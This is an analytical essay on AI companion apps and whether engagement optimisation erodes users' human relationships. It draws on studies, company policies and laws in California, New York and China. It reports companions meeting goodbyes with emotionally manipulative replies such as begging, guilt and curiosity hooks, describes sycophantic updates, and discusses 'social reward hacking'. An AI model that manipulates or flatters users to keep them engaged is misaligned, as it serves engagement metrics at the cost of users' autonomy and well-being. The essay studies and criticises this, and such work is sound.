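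Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to a goodbye were emotionally manipulative. The share was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced none. Common tactics included complaining that the user was leaving too soon and implying the companion would suffer.

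De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these replies worked by asking 1,161 adults to chat with an AI companion for fifteen minutes, then choose and send a goodbye message. The companion gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or carry on. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
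|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has something more to tell | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, evidently refers to the number of messages. The largest increase in time was about sixfold, or less than a minute and a half. People who received the hint stayed because they were curious, and others wrote back because they were angry. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite. A company would be wrong to treat those extra messages as a sign of satisfaction.

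The audit does not establish how the tactics arose. Engagement optimisation could have produced them, but so could a developer's instructions or fiction in the training data in which lovers plead with each other to stay. Chai had published its method of training for engagement two years earlier, yet it had the lowest rate of the five. The experiments measured only a few minutes after a goodbye, so they show that a companion can delay someone who is leaving, but not that it weakens their desire to see friends.

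### What companies measure

Irvine and colleagues wrote in 2023 that companies often aim to improve retention, typically measured thirty days after a user's first conversation. Newer evidence suggests that use and retention are still very important to companies. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that Musk promoted a measure called "user active seconds" in meetings at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told OpenAI's staff in October 2025 that the chatbot's newer, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

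How much a company gains from heavy use depends on how it earns its money. MiniMax, which makes the companion app Talkie, lists subscriptions, in-app token purchases and online marketing among the sources of income for its consumer products. Advertising and token sales generally bring in more when people use an app more. A flat subscription brings in the same amount regardless of use, and every reply adds to the company's computing costs, so the most profitable subscriber would pay every month and talk very little. A company that relies on flat subscriptions therefore has good reason to keep users coming back but little reason to increase the hours they spend on the app.

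### Whether satisfied customers prevent the problem

Companies can reply that manipulation is bad business, since they profit most from users who stay satisfied for years. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company cares less about how long people spend using ChatGPT than about whether they did what they came to do. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes their return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

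Some evidence supports this reply. Users' complaints led to the withdrawal of the flattering update within days, and participants who read the coercive farewells said they would be more likely to quit. In the trial of Ash, return visits rose while sessions became shorter, and users expressed more positive feelings. A man might well keep using an AI that helped him settle a quarrel with his brother.

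But users punish only what they notice and dislike. Hinting at something more to tell kept people longest, without making them more likely to say they would quit. OpenAI's users objected to the April update, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version, which replaced it and remained the default, was also sycophantic by the company's own account. Return visits don't show whether a person comes back because the AI is useful or because they no longer think of ringing anyone else.

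Measuring long-term satisfaction also fails as a safeguard if preferences can move. It would protect a user from an AI he dislikes, but not from one that changes what he likes. The man who has come to want six hours of each is satisfied, and he may stay satisfied for years.

### Whether the appeal wears off

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm AI lost much of its engagement advantage within a month, so selection may stop rewarding warmth if the company's tests last long enough. After the failed update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, which should help weed out behaviours that users soon tire of.

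Longer tests filter out only behaviours whose appeal fades. Chai's method still increased retention in thirty-day tests, so at least some of the behaviours it selected kept their appeal for that long. Carroll and colleagues' analysis suggests that lengthening the test would also favour slow effects that a short test cannot detect, such as a growing habit. Some participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial came to like the AI less while feeling sadder about losing it. If such feelings brought people back to an app, a company that measured whether users return would keep rewarding the AI's behaviour after people had stopped enjoying it.

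### The experiment nobody has published

No published study appears to have shown that optimising a deployed system reduced its users' desire for human company. The case for expecting this effect combines findings that optimisation can select for agreement and emotional pressure, and that agreement can slightly reduce satisfaction with other people. These findings come from different systems and users, and the effects may shrink when combined. Ibrahim and colleagues compared an AI that always took the user's side with one that never did, whereas a single round of optimisation at Slingshot AI changed how often users agreed with Ash by less than two percentage points. One such update would probably have little or no effect on anyone's friendships, but many updates in the same direction could have a larger effect.

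Companies could collect the missing evidence at little expense. They already assign users at random to different versions of an AI and compare how many return. They could also ask some users in each group how much time they had spent with friends that week, and whether they would rather talk to a friend or the AI if both were available. With 6,700 people in each group, as in the trial of Ash, the comparison could detect a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations if everyone answered. If only one in ten answered, it could still detect a difference of about 0.15, which is smaller than the effect of sycophancy on social satisfaction in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial. The company would have to check that which version people used did not affect who answered. It would also need to keep asking for months, since a change in what people want may appear long after a change in how often they log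 in.

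## Which preferences a companion should serve, and what has been proposed

Suppose the man who talks to an AI most evenings now prefers it to his friends. He sees them once a month, does not miss them and says he is happy. The AI may have changed the preferences he uses to judge it, so a developer who wants to serve him has to decide which preferences to follow.

### Four standards for one contented user

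The AI serves the man badly by the preferences he had before he used it, since he wanted to see his friends every week. The AI cannot have tampered with those preferences, which is the main reason to trust them. But going by them would hold him forever to what he wanted at the start. If a student arrives at university dreading parties and leaves enjoying them, nobody thinks his classmates have wronged him. The man also formed his earlier preferences before he had ever talked to an AI companion, so he may simply have learned that he enjoys it.

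The AI serves him well if we judge it by his present preferences. Using this standard respects the person he has become, but it also means approving of any change to his preferences that succeeds. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* reports that participants in the *Science* study of sycophantic AI trusted sycophantic replies more and said they were more likely to return for them. A company that went by users' present preferences would conclude that the flattery was helping them.

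A developer could instead ask what the man would endorse on reflection. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished desires to do things from second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. Two addicts may crave a drug equally, but one wishes he didn't and the other is glad he does. Similarly, the man might want to talk to the AI tonight but wish he wanted his friends' company more. An AI that kept him talking would then serve a desire he would rather not have.

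This man is contented, though, so he resembles the willing addict. Frankfurt's account concerns how a person's desires fit together and largely leaves out how they arose. If the AI has changed what the man wants, it could also have changed what he wants to want, for instance by agreeing whenever he called his friends shallow. His endorsement would mean more if he first learned how the company had selected the AI's replies, then spent some weeks without the AI and several evenings with his friends. Few users will ever do this, and any prediction of what they would conclude is a guess.

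The last standard is his well-being, judged independently of what he says, by such things as his health or whether anyone would help him in a crisis. This standard can detect harm that he hasn't noticed. But trial averages are weak evidence about one contented man, and he may reasonably accept some risk to his health for something he values, as mountaineers do.

For an adult, endorsement after informed reflection seems the best of these standards. Signs of poor well-being are a good reason to prompt that reflection, but they can't replace it. All four standards leave out the loss to his brother, who may miss him.

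### Adaptive preferences

Long before AI companions, philosophers studied a similar problem in people who come to want only what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He called such preferences adaptive. They adjust to the available options without the person noticing, unlike desires that a person changes deliberately. Elster also distinguished them from preferences learned through experience. Someone who has tried both options and learned which he likes should keep his preference when his options change, whereas the fox may want the grapes again once he can reach them.

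A patient who has no visitors and decides he never wanted any fits the fable well. The contented man fits it less well, because nobody took his friends away. Elster argued that necessity cannot have shaped a want if the person is free to act on it and free not to. So the man's preference is not sour grapes while his friends would still welcome him. It could become sour grapes if, after two years of refusals, they stop inviting him and he then decides he never enjoyed their company.

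In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum used adaptive preferences to argue that satisfaction is poor evidence of a good life. She described women in India who accepted lower pay than men for heavier work because they had never known anything else. She proposed replacing satisfaction with a list of central capabilities, which are things everyone should be able to do. One is affiliation, which includes living with other people and showing concern for them. People may choose not to use a capability, as when someone with plenty of food fasts, but a starving person doesn't have that choice.

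By this standard, the AI has harmed the man if it has left him with nobody to call or without the skill to make up after a quarrel, but not if he could go back to his friends and prefers not to. Nussbaum was writing about poverty and subordination, and few people would call this man oppressed. Her distinction is still useful because it replaces a question about his tastes with one that researchers can investigate, namely whether he could go back. But friendships tend to lapse when nobody keeps them up, so he may have to see his friends occasionally to keep that option.

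Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) replies to such arguments. It argues that people often adapt sensibly to what is possible, and that whether an adapted preference deserves respect depends on the person's own appraisal of it. That appraisal requires reflection, which is difficult to do independently of an AI one talks to every night.

### Socioaffective alignment

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) brought these questions into AI research in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. They call for "socioaffective" alignment, which means aligning an AI with human goals while accounting for how the user and the AI influence each other. A close relationship with an AI can change both what the user wants and how they rate what they get.

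They call the resulting failure "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences or perceptions in ways that earn it short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or higher ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Their examples include flattery and companions that try to talk users out of deleting the app. They worry most when nobody intends the problem, because people know how to guard against a hostile outsider.

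Kirk and colleagues then describe three dilemmas that arise within one person, and connect each to a basic psychological need:

- Competence: should the AI please him now, or challenge him if that would benefit him later?
- Autonomy: how can his choices remain his own when the AI keeps influencing what he wants?
- Relatedness: how should he balance good AI company against his need for people?

One of their suggestions for the first dilemma is "friction by design", meaning small obstacles that stop people from relying on AI for everything. Before drafting the man's message to his brother, an AI might ask him what he would say.

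The framework combines reflection with independently judged well-being. It would judge how the man is doing by how well his three needs are met, and Kirk and colleagues also want systems to help users recognise patterns they would not endorse if they were aware of them. The framework does not settle what to do when a user's reflection conflicts with the judgment of his well-being. Kirk and colleagues accept that AI company may meet the need for relatedness in some ways, so the man could score well on all three needs while his friendships lapse. Their proposal would also reduce users' privacy, because a company can flag unhealthy patterns only by examining intimate conversations for them.

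### The charge of paternalism

Nobody has given AI companies the authority to decide how much their customers should like their friends. Books, cities and marriages also change what people want, and nobody has to prove that people would have endorsed those changes beforehand. Experts have been confidently wrong about how other people should live, as when psychiatrists classed homosexuality as an illness. The preference for human company may be a prejudice of sociable people. The man's friends may be unkind to him, and he may know much better than any developer what he gets from seeing them.

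Appealing to what a person would endorse on reflection can make matters worse. Isaiah Berlin warned in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that people who claim to speak for someone's "real" self can ignore what he says while insisting that they are obeying him. An AI would be doing much the same if it steered a contented man towards his brother every night because it had calculated that he would approve on reflection. A popular assistant could do this to millions of people.

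This is a good argument against overriding what the man says he wants, but not against restraining the company. He could still talk to the app for as long as he likes if rules stopped it from pleading with him when he says goodbye, or stopped the company from selecting replies because they keep users away from other people. The objection also depends on his preference being his own, and optimisation for engagement is a reason to doubt that.

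Defaults remain difficult because the company must choose some level of warmth, and any level will influence the user. Users could make part of that choice themselves by setting limits before a conversation starts. In the social media experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most people who were offered such limits used them. The case for deciding on someone's behalf is much stronger with children, who have had less chance to find out what friendship is like.

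### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they want

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The spec is now organised around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of them is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

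The new version comes close to the standard of reflection and includes a safeguard against Berlin's worry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes an instruction for the model to consider how a user might respond if shown consequences he had overlooked or given a chance to think again. The model may point out, for example, that he could regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what he will eventually decide as a decision he has already made. Under this approach, ChatGPT could ask the man whether he is happy seeing his friends so rarely, and would then accept his answer.

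Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance in difficult cases such as the contented man's. The revision also removes most of the detailed guidance on style, and style should now adapt to what people prefer. If warmth counts as style, the model will give him whatever warmth he has come to like, so his present preferences will still decide the matter.

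In October 2025 OpenAI also amended the Spec to make explicit that the model should support and respect users' real-world relationships, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. It also added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, OpenAI promised to optimise for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial" time on its site. That leaves open who judges the benefit, which matters because the man would call all his time with the AI beneficial. OpenAI also says that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, according to Newsroom America.

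Anthropic relies on reflection more openly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) says that Claude should not encourage engagement or reliance that is against a person's genuine interest, but accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. It also says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, and the contented man would probably say it already is.

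Neither company appears to have published a test of whether its policy protects users' friendships. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* reports evaluations of sycophancy and of conversations about suicide and self-harm. Less sycophancy may help friendships indirectly, but an evaluation of Claude's replies cannot show whether users still see their friends.

### What the law requires

California, New York and China all have laws in force on AI companions, but only China's deals directly with dependence and human contact.

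| | California (SB 243) | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2026 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
| Disclosure that it is an AI | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always to known minors | At the start of use and every three hours | To all users |
| Reminders about long use | Every three hours, for known minors | None | Every two hours, for users who show signs of dependence |
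| Dependence and human contact | No direct rule | No direct rule | Providers must not induce dependence or design services to replace social interaction |
| Leaving a conversation | No direct rule | No direct rule | Providers must not obstruct it |

An early version of California's SB 243 would have gone further by requiring companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. In July 2025 the bill still targeted engagement-maximising strategies that manipulate users emotionally, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The legislature dropped these provisions before the governor approved the bill in October (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025).

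The remaining provisions mostly concern disclosure, suicide prevention and minors. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, according to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*. Companies must also report each year how often they refer users to crisis services, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Those reports will not show whether users are losing touch with other people.

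New York's law requires companies to notify users of all ages every three hours, but the notice only has to state that the user is not communicating with a human. Companies must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

China's rules for AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026, and Xinhua (2026) described them as aimed at curbing emotional dependency. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets them out article by article. Providers must not cater to users excessively, induce dependence or damage users' real relationships. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly. Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual family members, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services. Minors may use only a special mode with time limits and reminders of reality, and parents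 can block particular characters.

These rules cover services that imitate a personality and provide continuing emotional interaction, but not work assistants or services that answer factual questions. Most people in Britain and America who use AI for company use general assistants, so a similar exclusion there could leave out much of the behaviour that concerns legislators. How much the rules cover in China will depend largely on how regulators treat assistants that people also confide in.

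Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, thought that an earlier draft of the rules could impose significant burdens on companies. The fines in the final version are small, with a maximum of 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious violations and twice that if a violation harms someone's life or health. Regulators can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which is a much greater threat to a large company.

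Regulators will find it difficult to decide when a service has "damaged" a relationship. The man's friendships have faded and he is content, so a regulator would have to show that the AI caused the change and that the change counts as damage. The rules on leaving a conversation are easier to enforce, because an inspector can say goodbye to the companion and see how it responds.

### Whether the measures protect human contact

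Neither the two-hour nor the three-hour interval for break reminders appears to rest on a published test. Both are far longer than the daily conversations in the month-long trials that found changes in preference or contact, so those conversations would not normally have triggered a reminder. Reminders might help people who talk to a companion all evening, but someone who takes a break may watch television instead of calling a friend. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* mentions that ChatGPT also has break reminders, so the company could test their effect by randomly varying them.

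The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, in which self-set limits reduced social media use. But a limit people choose may work better than a notice they dismiss, and the experiment did not measure contact with friends.

**Disclosure.** Telling people that they are talking to an AI protects those who would otherwise be deceived, but it is unlikely to do much for other users' friendships. Participants in the month-long trials knew they were talking to an AI, and their stated preferences still moved towards AI.

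Repeated reminders could even do harm. In *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026), Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that an isolated person may feel more alone when reminded that his one source of support is not human. They add that some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, so a reminder might encourage them to tell it more. Shi and colleagues' finding that people chose the AI largely to avoid judgement makes this plausible. But Laestadius and Campos-Castillo rely on research on related questions and did not test the reminders themselves. New York's notices have not been directly tested either.

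**Referral to friends.** An AI could suggest that the man ring his brother, but no trial appears to have measured whether such suggestions increase contact. In research on contacting old friends, encouragement alone did not help, but people who first spent a few minutes messaging current friends were more likely to write to an old one. This result and the benefit Dunn's team found from rehearsing with an AI both suggest that help with the first message may achieve more than advice to send one.

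A fixed rule could also backfire. The Decoder reports that Anthropic gives "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of a rule that can have bad effects. Anthropic worries that Claude would learn to protect itself instead of helping the person. A user with a violent family would also have good reason to resent being sent back to them.

**Less warm or less agreeable defaults** are the only kind of measure for which randomised trials have tested something close to the proposed change. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, less agreement had small benefits for social satisfaction but not for time spent with others. In the British trial, less warmth had no measurable benefit for social health. So there is better evidence for making an AI less agreeable than for making it less warm.

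An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company can train and test warmth and sycophancy independently (*The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality*, 2025). The design of Ibrahim and colleagues' trial supports that claim, and a developer that can separate the two has little reason to make its AI cold. Coldness can also hurt people who have nobody else. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* quotes an instruction that Claude should be especially careful not to let users become emotionally attached to it, and one reader replied that this is particularly bad for users who have no other relationships.

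**An easy exit.** The farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues support China's rule against obstructing a user who wants to leave, but nobody has tested whether people spend more time with friends when leaving is easier. Even so, this rule needs less evidence than the others because it helps people do what they have just said they want to do.

No one appears to have tested how China's ban on virtual partners for minors or California's three-hour reminders affect friendships. The main trials recruited adults, except for a few that used university students, and the surveys of teenagers cannot show what a ban would do. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. Researchers could have asked the same teenagers before and after the change how often they saw their friends and whether they had moved to another AI. China's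 age limits offer a similar opportunity, because a companion service must treat people differently just before and just after they turn 18.
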